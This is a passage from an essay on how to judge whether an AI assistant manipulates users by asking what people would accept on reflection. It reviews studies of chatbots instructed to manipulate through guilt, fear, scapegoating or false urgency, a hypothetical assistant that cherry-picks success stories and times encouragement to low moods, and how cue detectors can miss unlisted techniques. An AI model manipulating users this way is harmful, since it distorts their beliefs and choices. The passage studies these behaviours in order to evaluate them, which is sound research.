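| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism | Simulated feelings; a human name |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattery; agreeing with whatever the user thinks |
| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults; cherry-picked information |
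| Lower | Personalisation | Adapting to the user's views or mood |

Dana's complaints are surprisingly low in this ranking. Selective stories count as cherry-picking, an intermediate risk, and encouragement timed to her moods is a form of personalisation. El-Sayed and colleagues note, however, that personalisation can make worse mechanisms more effective. They also call the ranking inexact and use it only to decide which mechanisms to work on first.

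### What DeepMind found when it counted the cues

A mechanism standard has a practical advantage because researchers can look for the mechanisms in transcripts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which DeepMind published in March 2026, did this and also measured whether people changed their minds. Its nine experiments used Gemini 3 Pro and covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India).

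Participants first indicated, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether they supported a policy such as facial recognition by police, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two fictitious health supplements they preferred. Akbulut and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Some chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative techniques. Others chatted with a model that had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and that was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest read cards that argued for one side.

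Afterwards, participants gave their view again. People who had started out against the promoted side counted as changing their minds if they crossed the midpoint. People who had started out neutral or in favour counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. These percentages come from the study's counts:

| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Cards |
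|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Public policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The study also measured behaviour. About 40% of people who talked to either model about policy were willing to sign a petition for the promoted side, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. In finance, 62% and 60% of those who talked to the two models staked part of a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. Effects on donations, paying for a supplement and asking for professional advice were too small to distinguish from chance. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

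Akbulut and colleagues measured process by having another language model search the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal.

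The instructions more than tripled the rate of cues, but the share of people who changed sides on policy rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The individual cues didn't predict effects consistently. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. These are only correlations, not adjusted for the number of comparisons. For example, the model may have turned to fear when a participant was already resisting.

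This undermines attempts to estimate a chatbot's influence on people by counting cues. It matters less for a process standard, which judges how a chatbot tries to influence people, so a guilt trip counts even if it fails. The measures of changed belief don't identify manipulation either, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance, a conversation may simply have helped people engage with the technical details more than the cards did.

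Participants in the policy experiments barely noticed the difference between the models, rating the manipulative one 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other 4.25. They gave these ratings before the debriefing, so they were judging as their actual selves rather than their informed selves.

### How much fear is too much?

Any process standard that mentions emotion has to specify when an emotion is faulty. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as one that stimulates "excessive" negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing dangers, and scapegoating as laying blame "unfairly". To apply these definitions, a judge has to know how much fear a policy deserves and who is to blame.

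The study shows how difficult this is. The language model that searched for cues was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set with many borderline cases. When experts rated a small sample of the harder set, their agreement with the language model was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with ordinary raters was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues take the experts' higher agreement with the language model as a sign that it had learned a more stable idea of the cues, but 0.15 is still very low.

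Even so, the process standard isn't circular in the way the reflection test is. How frightened someone should be of a disease depends on how common and how deadly it is, and we can look that up without knowing what manipulation is. Guilt is harder to judge, because whether Dana ought to feel guilty about leaving a ward short of nurses is a moral question, and people who agree on all the facts may answer it differently.

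A list of manipulative techniques can also miss new ones. El-Sayed and colleagues say that an exhaustive list of mechanisms isn't feasible, and the later study tracked only eight cues. These don't include selective stories or encouragement timed to low moods, so Dana's assistant could get a perfect score. Training that penalised only the listed cues might also push a system towards unlisted techniques. A general standard such as Noggle's would cover those techniques, but the disagreement over borderline cases suggests that it is harder to apply consistently.

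A process standard can also condemn influence that people want. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people seek persuasive coaching in education, weight loss and other skills. They also describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming a client about his body, and they concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A detector that searches for appeals to guilt would flag the shaming whether the client found it cruel or had hired the coach for it.

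### Cues first, then reflection

These weaknesses suggest a hybrid standard, in which process cues are grounds for alleging manipulation and the person's reflection decides disputed cases. It resembles Goodin's two-part test, but uses the person's judgment on reflection instead of her putative will.

An evaluator could first search for a broad list of cues, including cherry-picking and adaptation to mood. She would condemn clear abuses such as threats and lies immediately, unless the person had agreed to them, as a reader of murder mysteries agrees to false clues. For the other cues, she would ask whether the person would reject the influence after informed reflection free of all the listed cues. This avoids circularity because she checks the reflection for those cues, not for manipulation. A client whose coach shames him can then clear the coach if he hired the coach to do so, or confirm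 the charge of manipulation if he finds the shaming cruel.

The hybrid also helps when a person's answer depends on how they learn the facts. Someone must then get the benefit of the doubt, and the cue is a reason not to give it to the influencer. Dana endorsed the assistant's influence in four of the six orders in which she could learn the three facts. That might be enough to clear an adviser who had done nothing suspicious, but an assistant that hid the failures from her should need her approval in nearly all six orders.

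Reflection can make an evaluator's accusations more accurate while making her miss more manipulation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and that a search for cues flags 90 of those along with 90 harmless ones. Suppose people then reflect on the flagged conversations and clear 80% of the harmless ones, but mistakenly clear 20% of the manipulative ones. The evaluator condemns 72 manipulative conversations and 18 harmless ones, so 80% of her accusations are correct instead of 50%. But she misses 28 manipulative conversations instead of 10. Reflection after the search can only clear flagged conversations, so it never catches a technique that the search missed. To find new techniques, she would also have to investigate complaints about conversations without any cues.

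The evaluator's mistakes will also fall mostly on people whom the influence has changed. In the case of the lonely man who came to prefer his truthful chatbot to other people, the chatbot would probably trigger a cue for building rapport, and he would then clear it himself. The evaluator could refuse to let reflection overrule certain cues, such as isolating people or teaching them to doubt their own perception, because these damage the judgement that reflection depends on. That seems sensible for gaslighting. Rapport is more difficult because good teachers and therapists build it too, and the evaluator was supposed to use the man's own verdict to decide whether this rapport was manipulative.

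## Asking real people to reflect

The obvious way for an evaluator to settle disputed cases by reflection is to find people whom an assistant has influenced, tell them how it did so, give them time to think, and ask whether they mind. None of them will know everything relevant, but the more modest versions of the test require only a few facts about the influence, which researchers can supply. Psychologists, pollsters and economists have used similar methods for decades, usually for other purposes.

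### Debriefing

Psychologists who deceive people in experiments usually explain the deception afterwards, in a debriefing. This comes close to what the reflection test requires, because the influence is over, the participant learns how it worked, and the researcher can ask what the participant thinks of it.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) debriefed 488 people in the United States about manipulative AI advice. Each participant picked a topic they felt unsure about, such as whether to trust companies with personal data, and sent a chatbot seven to ten messages. The researchers told the chatbot to steer them towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda. About half of the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply that it could be manipulative, and from then on they saw labels for its tactics and hidden aims.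 The others learned about the manipulation only after the conversation.

People without the labels moved 15.3 points on a 0-to-100 scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with the labels moved 3.3. Everyone then learned what the chatbot had been trying to do and rated its advice again from 1 to 7.

| Rating of the advice | Told afterwards: before and after debriefing | Told during the chat: before and after debriefing |
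|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91, then 3.93 | 3.76, then 3.15 |
| Biased | 4.30, then 5.28 | 5.55, then 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74, then 4.09 | 3.70, then 3.29 |
| Intend to act on it | 4.24, then 3.63 | 3.23, then 2.81 |

By the end, everyone knew the chatbot's aim, yet the people without labels, who found out late, still had a higher opinion of its advice. This could mean that the timing of information affects people's verdicts, much as the order of the three facts affected Dana's. But the people with labels had also seen far more detail, including the manipulative phrases highlighted in the chatbot's replies. And the people without labels had moved 15 points towards the chatbot's view, so they may have been judging its advice by beliefs it had given them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

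Its measures also fall short of the schema. Participants rated the advice, but nobody asked them whether they accepted being influenced in that way. (They did say whether the chatbot's hidden aim was morally wrong, but Smith and colleagues don't report the answers.) They gave all their ratings in one sitting of about half an hour. They also didn't rate the original belief again after the debriefing, so we can't tell whether the 15-point shift went away.

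An older study gives some reason to think that it might not have. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave people false scores on an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores did. Observers who watched the task and overheard the debriefing made the same mistake. The participants in the two experiments were 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. One likely explanation is that people think of reasons for their success, such as being a good judge of character, and still believe those reasons after they learn that the score meant nothing.

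The same could happen to Dana. She has heard only success stories, and may have come up with her own explanation of why people who study music abroad tend to flourish. An evaluator then tells her about the failures the assistant left out. She accepts this, still believes that most people flourish, and says the selection did no harm because the picture was about right. She has the information the test requires, but it hasn't changed the belief her verdict depends on.

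Ross and colleagues also found that most of the false beliefs people had formed about themselves disappeared once the experimenters explained that first impressions tend to outlast the evidence for them. More recent results are mixed. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs and false memories had declined, and people were less inclined to believe fake stories they hadn't seen before. In her dissertation, however, Miketta found that debriefing failed to undo the effects of false negative feedback, which still lowered people's well-being a day or more later. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* calls the evidence that debriefings work scant. Correcting a news story may be easier than correcting what someone has come to feel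 about herself, and Dana's assistant affected both her beliefs and her hopes.

Asking the question can also bias the answer. Carroll and colleagues warn that people asked whether a system changed their behaviour may say yes because they tend to agree with what a researcher suggests. Someone who has just read a page about an assistant's tricks can easily guess that the researcher expects her to object. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often people object to honest advice after reading an equally detailed explanation of how it worked.

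### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to hand them the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. People pointed out the swap only 13% of the time. In most other cases they gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

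The same trick also worked on moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 to 9 on a clipboard. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come away, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

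Participants corrected a reversal, or said afterwards that something had felt wrong, 44% of the time when the statements were general principles and 50% of the time when they were current political issues. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued clearly for the position they had just opposed. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Even when participants had chosen the end of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

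If Dana's verdict on her assistant is like this, an evaluator could tell her that she had objected or that she hadn't, and she could give a good defence of either verdict.

But a person can notice a swap and not mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a computer. The computer swapped each person's choice eight times. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, they picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs, and seldom picked a pair that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Ten participants never mentioned a swap, yet they later identified between six and seven of the eight on average. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

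Eight swaps on a screen are easier to catch than two on a clipboard, and some participants may have worked out the answers from the sheet instead of remembering them. Still, 30 of the 41 brought up the swaps before anyone explained the experiment. Other studies also find a large gap between what people mention at the time and what they report later. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents caught about one swap in ten as it happened, but said afterwards that they had noticed more than half. Warnings don't seem to solve the problem. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested 119 people on decisions like those eyewitnesses make, and warnings helped them notice swaps sooner but not more often.

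Dana may not know her own verdict, or she may know it and keep it to herself out of politeness or because she assumes the assistant is supposed to work that way. An evaluator doesn't have to decide which is right, because either way her not complaining is weak evidence that she accepts the influence. Similarly, participants in the experiment by Smith and colleagues challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, even with its tactics labelled on the screen.

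This is a particular problem for the "would reject" wording of the test, because an evaluator who only listens for objections will count every silent person as content. She should ask each person directly and make it easy to say no. She could also borrow Hall's trick by reading some people's verdicts back to them in reverse. If someone defends the reversed verdict, her original one probably wasn't firm. (The evaluator would then have to debrief her about that as well.)

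### Approval now, regret later

Asking people straight after a conversation may be too soon, because they may feel regret only after acting on the advice. In DeepMind's study of manipulation, participants who hadn't yet been debriefed found the manipulative model as helpful as the other model.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to look for such regret. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated how far each conversation could "disempower" the user. Sharma and colleagues use this word to mean leading her to false beliefs, judgements that don't reflect her values, or actions that go against them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

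The models also searched for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%, which would be about 720 and 270 conversations. In one group of roughly 50 cases, users had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to partners, relatives or former partners, and many regretted it at once. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." In a similar number of cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of their lives, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of these users still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

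This difference is a reason to doubt regret as a test, because regret is most likely when a bad outcome is quick and obvious. A person who sends the wrong message to an ex-boyfriend may find within minutes that he has blocked her. Someone who wrongly believes that her colleagues are spying on her may never get such a clear correction, and may treat each new coincidence as further proof. People may also regret the outcome rather than the influence. If the ex-boyfriend had replied warmly, the same user might have thanked Claude for the message.

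Sharma and colleagues compared these signs with users' approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values, but this is partly because the models often identified those cases by the user's regret.

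The study therefore doesn't show the same people approving at first and regretting it later. It looks at conversations one at a time, and detects regret only if the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and the results cover only Claude. Compared with the schema, the study has real influences and real consequences, but it doesn't control the reflection and, most importantly, gives users no information. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use that followed the same people for longer, but those trials measured well-being, not what people thought of the influence.

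### A weekend of deliberation

Deliberative Polling gives people much more to reflect with. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method because ordinary polls record opinions that people have hardly thought about. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and send them a briefing booklet with arguments on each side. They then bring participants together, usually for a weekend, to talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. At the end, participants answer the original survey again.

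One of the best-documented cases is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Before the event, 79% of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally. Afterwards, 40% did. Democrats' support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys at home, so the researchers could separate the effect of the event from that of the week's news.

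Critics object that the briefing booklet and the moderators shape such results. Fishkin usually has an advisory committee with opposing views check the booklet, and trains moderators not to give their own opinions. These safeguards help against obvious bias, but the committee can still approve a booklet that leaves out an argument none of its members thought of, and a moderator can change a discussion just by choosing whom to call on next. The control group shows that the weekend changed people's minds, but not which part of it did. To find out whether the booklet mattered, organisers would have to randomly give some groups a different one that the committee considered equally fair.

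As a model for the reflection test, Deliberative Polling gives people plenty of time and information but does less to protect their independence. Dana could spend a weekend with the assistant's transcripts, its developers, some musicians and some people who came home and went back to nursing. She would understand her case far better than after reading a page of facts. But she would also hear from a persuasive ex-musician and notice which opinions the others at her table liked. Both are new influences, and someone might reasonably ask whether she would endorse them on reflection. Deliberative Polls are also used to work out what the public should do, while the reflection test is about what one person minds. Averaging people's answers suits the first purpose better.

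### Reconsidering a choice

Economists have tried a narrower kind of reflection, in which people check their choices against rules they accept. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Under a standard rule of rational choice, that change shouldn't reverse anyone's preference. People who break the rule may have made a mistake, or they may care about certainty and think the rule is wrong.

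Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people decide this for themselves. Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and then chose between lotteries. Some of the rules they were offered contradicted the standard ones, to check that people weren't just agreeing with everything. Most wanted to follow the standard rules, and most broke at least one. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed them each conflict between a rule and their choices, and let them change the choice, drop the rule or leave things as they were. People changed the choice to fit the rule in about half of the conflicts, and dropped the rule much less often.

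Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did something similar with almost 600 Cornell students and imaginary retirement investments. Before asking students about an inconsistency, they broke it into steps small enough to be obvious. The students' revised choices were more consistent with nearly all the rules, apart from one connected with regret. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had people read an argument for a rule they had broken, in a 1974 study, most stood by their choices. It seems to matter whether a person has accepted the rule herself or hears it from someone else.

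An evaluator could adapt this for Dana. Before she uses the assistant, she might agree that an adviser should mention failures as well as successes. If she later says she doesn't mind the selective stories, the evaluator can point out the conflict and ask which view she wants to change. Her answer would be more informative than a bare verdict, because it would show whether she had overlooked her own standard or given it up. The evaluator should still tell her that she may leave the conflict unresolved, since few people like to look inconsistent in front of a researcher.

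But consistency is only part of reflecting well. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues distinguish checking an attitude against one's other attitudes from checking it against new evidence. They borrow the example of Pat, a seventy-year-old grandfather who believes that children can flourish only if their parents are married. His views are consistent, but his son's children are flourishing even though their parents aren't married, and he can't bring himself to reconsider. A reconsideration experiment would detect nothing wrong with Pat. A debriefing would at least show him the evidence, though he might ignore it there too.

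### A trial of Dana's assistant

These methods can be combined in a trial. No ethics board should let an evaluator use selective stories to persuade nurses to quit their jobs, so the trial has to involve a smaller decision. For example, each participant could receive money for an evening class and have three weeks to choose between a music course and a safer option such as bookkeeping.

Participants first say which methods they would accept from an adviser. Their answers record what they authorised in advance and provide a rule to check their verdicts against. The evaluator then randomly assigns participants to three groups. The first talks to Dana's assistant, which promotes the music course by its usual methods. The second talks to a straightforward assistant that gives failures proportionate attention and ignores participants' moods. The third gets a brochure and no assistant.

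After three weeks, participants choose a course, and those with an assistant say whether they object to how it advised them. They then learn three facts about it, one at a time and in random order, and read an explanation of why first impressions tend to last. The evaluator asks again, offering the answers "I approve", "I don't mind" and "I object" so that she can apply either wording of the test. Three months later, she shows them the facts on one page and repeats the question. Half of the people who used Dana's assistant don't learn the facts until then, which is tolerable only because so little is at stake. The untouched group reads about Dana's assistant and says whether they would have objected to such advice.

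| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same facts in different orders | Verdicts depend on the order of learning (indeterminacy) |
| "Do you object to having heard those stories?" and "Would you object to hearing them now?", each put to a random half | Being informed changes the case (the conditional fallacy) |
| People who used Dana's assistant and untouched people who read about it | Using the assistant changed how people judge it |
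| People told at once and people told after three months | Late information has less effect on settled beliefs |
| People who used Dana's assistant and people who used the straightforward one | People object to its methods, and not just to any influence that a researcher explains |

The trial would have to be fairly large. If 50% of people object after one order of the facts and 35% after another, the evaluator needs about 170 people for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six orders require 1,020 people, all of them users of Dana's assistant who learn the facts at once. With ten facts, she could test only a tiny sample of the possible orders.

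Some results would be hard to interpret even with enough people. If 60% object after hearing the facts in one order and 30% after another, then at least 30% would have answered differently if they had heard the other order. But if 40% object after each order, the same 40% might object either way, or as many as 80% might change their answer, half in each direction. Asking people again after a different order helps only a little, because they remember the facts from the first time.

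The comparison with the untouched group has a similar limit. If 60% of untouched people would object and only 35% of users do, then using the assistant probably made people more tolerant of it. It may have worn down their standards, or they may have learned from experience that its encouragement was gentler than it sounds when described. The trial could measure the gap but couldn't show which group judged better, for the same reasons that a changed person's later approval may not count. An evening class would also change people less than a new career abroad, so the trial would provide the least evidence about large changes, where this problem matters most.

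The trial would not remove the circularity. Before it starts, someone has to choose the three facts, word them fairly and decide that the explanation of first impressions counts as help and not as pressure. No one can use the results to justify those decisions, because every verdict depends on them. The evaluator also has to decide how many objections are too many. If 35% of users object to Dana's assistant and 15% object to the straightforward one, a regulator may still ask whether the extra 20 points are enough to forbid Dana's assistant.

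The trial also studies people like Dana rather than Dana herself, who is the subject of the reflection test. She can hear the three facts for the first time only once, in one order, and after those weeks with the assistant, which may have changed her. An evaluator has to estimate from other people's answers what she would have said if she had heard the facts in one of the other five orders, or had never spent those weeks with the assistant.

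## Predicting what people would say on reflection

Evaluators also have to estimate people's answers because there are too many people to ask. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) cites a figure of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Debriefing 1,000 of them a day would take about 1,900 years. Asking also comes too late for an assistant deciding what to say next. Anthropic's warning sign for manipulation already relies on Claude predicting how a person would react.

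### Raising everyone's quiz score

Political scientists have long wanted to know how people would vote if they knew more about politics. They call the answer "enlightened preferences" and estimate it from surveys, without teaching anyone anything. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, describes the version developed by the political scientist Scott Althaus. The researcher asks people about a policy, records details such as their age, income and religion, and gives them a short quiz on politics. She then models how opinion varies with quiz scores among people from similar backgrounds. With a single background characteristic, the model could look like this:

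> P(support) = Λ(a + b × k + c × x + d × k × x)

Here k is the person's quiz score, from 0 to 1, and x is the background characteristic. The function Λ turns any number into a probability. The last term allows knowledge to affect some groups more than others. After estimating a, b, c and d from the survey, the researcher sets everyone's k to 1, keeps x unchanged, and calculates each person's new probability. The average of these probabilities is her estimate of informed public opinion.

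An evaluator could do the same for objections to an AI assistant. Suppose k measures how much users know about the assistant's methods, and x is 1 for people who mostly use it when they feel low and 0 for everyone else. With invented values of −2, 2, 0.5 and 1 for a, b, c and d, someone like Dana, with x = 1 and k = 0.2, would have a 29% chance of objecting. If her k were 1, the chance would be 82%.

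Larry Bartels applied this approach to American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He estimated that full information would have changed individual voters' chances of supporting a candidate by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have among informed voters. Althaus estimated average shifts of 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 for the public as a whole across many policy questions.

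Results can depend heavily on the model. In *As We Like It*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023) used a survey of 2,067 people to estimate how Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union would have gone if voters could have answered six political knowledge questions correctly. They estimated that support for remaining would have been 58.7%, compared with the actual 48.1%. Ahlstrom-Vij's earlier model of the same survey had put it at 54.5%.

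The method assumes that well-informed people differ from otherwise similar people only in what they know. But people who follow politics closely may also be more confident or more argumentative, and those traits could explain their opinions. Many users who understand how an AI assistant works will be programmers, who may object less because they are used to such things. The model could then predict that informed Dana would be as tolerant as a programmer.

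Following the same people over time is a better way to isolate the effect of knowledge. Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, compared American voters whose level of information changed during a campaign with similar voters whose level didn't. The two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but they voted alike on election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference lasted until the vote. Sekhon concludes only that paying more attention to the campaign made little difference to Americans' final choice, not that they vote as they would with perfect information.

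The researcher also has to decide which characteristics to hold fixed. If she holds none fixed, she predicts the same informed opinion for everyone, but if she holds all of a person's attitudes fixed, information can't change any of them. Althaus held party loyalty fixed, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen prefer to let it vary, because learning about the parties may change which one a person supports. Dana's evaluator would have to decide whether her loyalty to the hospital is part of who she is or something that reflection could change. Choosing which variables to include therefore raises the problem of the changed judge again.

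### Asking the family

Doctors need a similar prediction when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. In many countries, a relative must then try to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer.

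Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and the surrogates guessed their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either.

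Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule based on what most Americans want. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, even though only the surrogates had personal knowledge of the patient. These scenarios were probably easier than average.

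The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed predictor based on surveys of people with similar characteristics. Critics replied that even an accurate prediction would ignore the patient's own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggested training a language model on material by or about the individual patient, such as emails and medical records, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers, including two who had criticized the proposal, have since built a similar prototype that was right up to 70.6% of the time.

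Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that such a model is unnecessary if a patient's messages reveal what she would want, because her family and doctors can read them for themselves, with their dates and context. If the messages don't reveal this, the model will substitute what people in general tend to say, in a convincing imitation of her voice. Marchegiani would instead have an AI system find the relevant messages and show them word for word.

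The second half of the dilemma is stronger than the first. A woman may never have mentioned countdown clocks, but hundreds of small complaints about being rushed could still suggest that she would object to one. A model may combine so many weak clues better than a tired relative would. Showing the original messages also leaves some of the old problems unsolved, because the system has to choose which messages to show and in what order.

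Another use of these predictions avoids much of the difficulty. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that the model could draft a person's instructions while she can still correct them. An assistant's developer could do this for Dana before she starts asking for career advice. From what she has already said, a model might predict that she doesn't want to discuss big decisions after a night shift, and she could accept, change or delete that rule. The prediction would then help her give prior authorisation instead of replacing her answer.

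### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses detailed information about a particular person to answer questions as she would. An evaluator could tell Dana's twin the three facts about her assistant in all six orders, starting afresh each time. The evaluator could also build a twin from what Dana wrote before she used the assistant. If the twins responded as Dana would, the evaluator could make comparisons that no experiment on Dana herself can provide.

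The best-known early attempt dates from 2024, when researchers simulated about a thousand Americans from two-hour interviews. They reported that the simulations predicted people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, have since repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

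| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same material, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

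A twin can look more accurate than it is when its accuracy is compared with people's own consistency. The twins built from both interviews and surveys were 92% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been 75% as accurate. The twins therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. That is still much better than predicting from demographic details, which added almost nothing to the baseline.

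The extra information didn't help predict what people did in games played for real money, such as one in which they decided how much to share with someone else. The twins' choices came closer than people's to earning the most possible, a pattern Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality. If a person shares her money with a stranger and her twin keeps it, the twin doesn't show what she would do on reflection. The reflecting self is supposed to reason well, but sharing isn't necessarily a mistake.

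Twins did worse on a wider range of questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored each twin by how close its answers came to the person's, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic details, 0.734 for a model given no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20, so if a twin was unusually willing to share an article, for example, that was weak evidence that the person was too.

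The newer model may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The questions probably matter too, because a long interview about someone's life and politics reveals more about their political and religious attitudes than about how they would react to an unfamiliar product. Dana's verdict on her assistant's methods seems closer to a reaction to an unfamiliar product.

A model can also have a low average error and still fail to predict individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. Many models had low average errors because their answers stayed close to the population average, and even the best model, GPT-4, was only a limited exception. A model that predicts the average user's reaction is therefore no better suited to Dana's case than the law's average-consumer standard.

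Models are more useful for comparing groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), simulated populations got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. An evaluator might therefore learn whether older users would object more than younger ones, but she would have less reason to trust a simulated figure for how many would object. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer typically differed from people's by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error she should expect from surveying only ten people.

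The plan to give Dana's twin the facts in six orders works only if the order affects the twin as it would affect Dana. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), an earlier set of twins, built from the same people's answers, reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. Language models also react to irrelevant details in a question, such as how polite it is. If Dana's twin changes its verdict when the order changes, the evaluator may therefore have learned only about the language model.

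### Predicting who will change their mind

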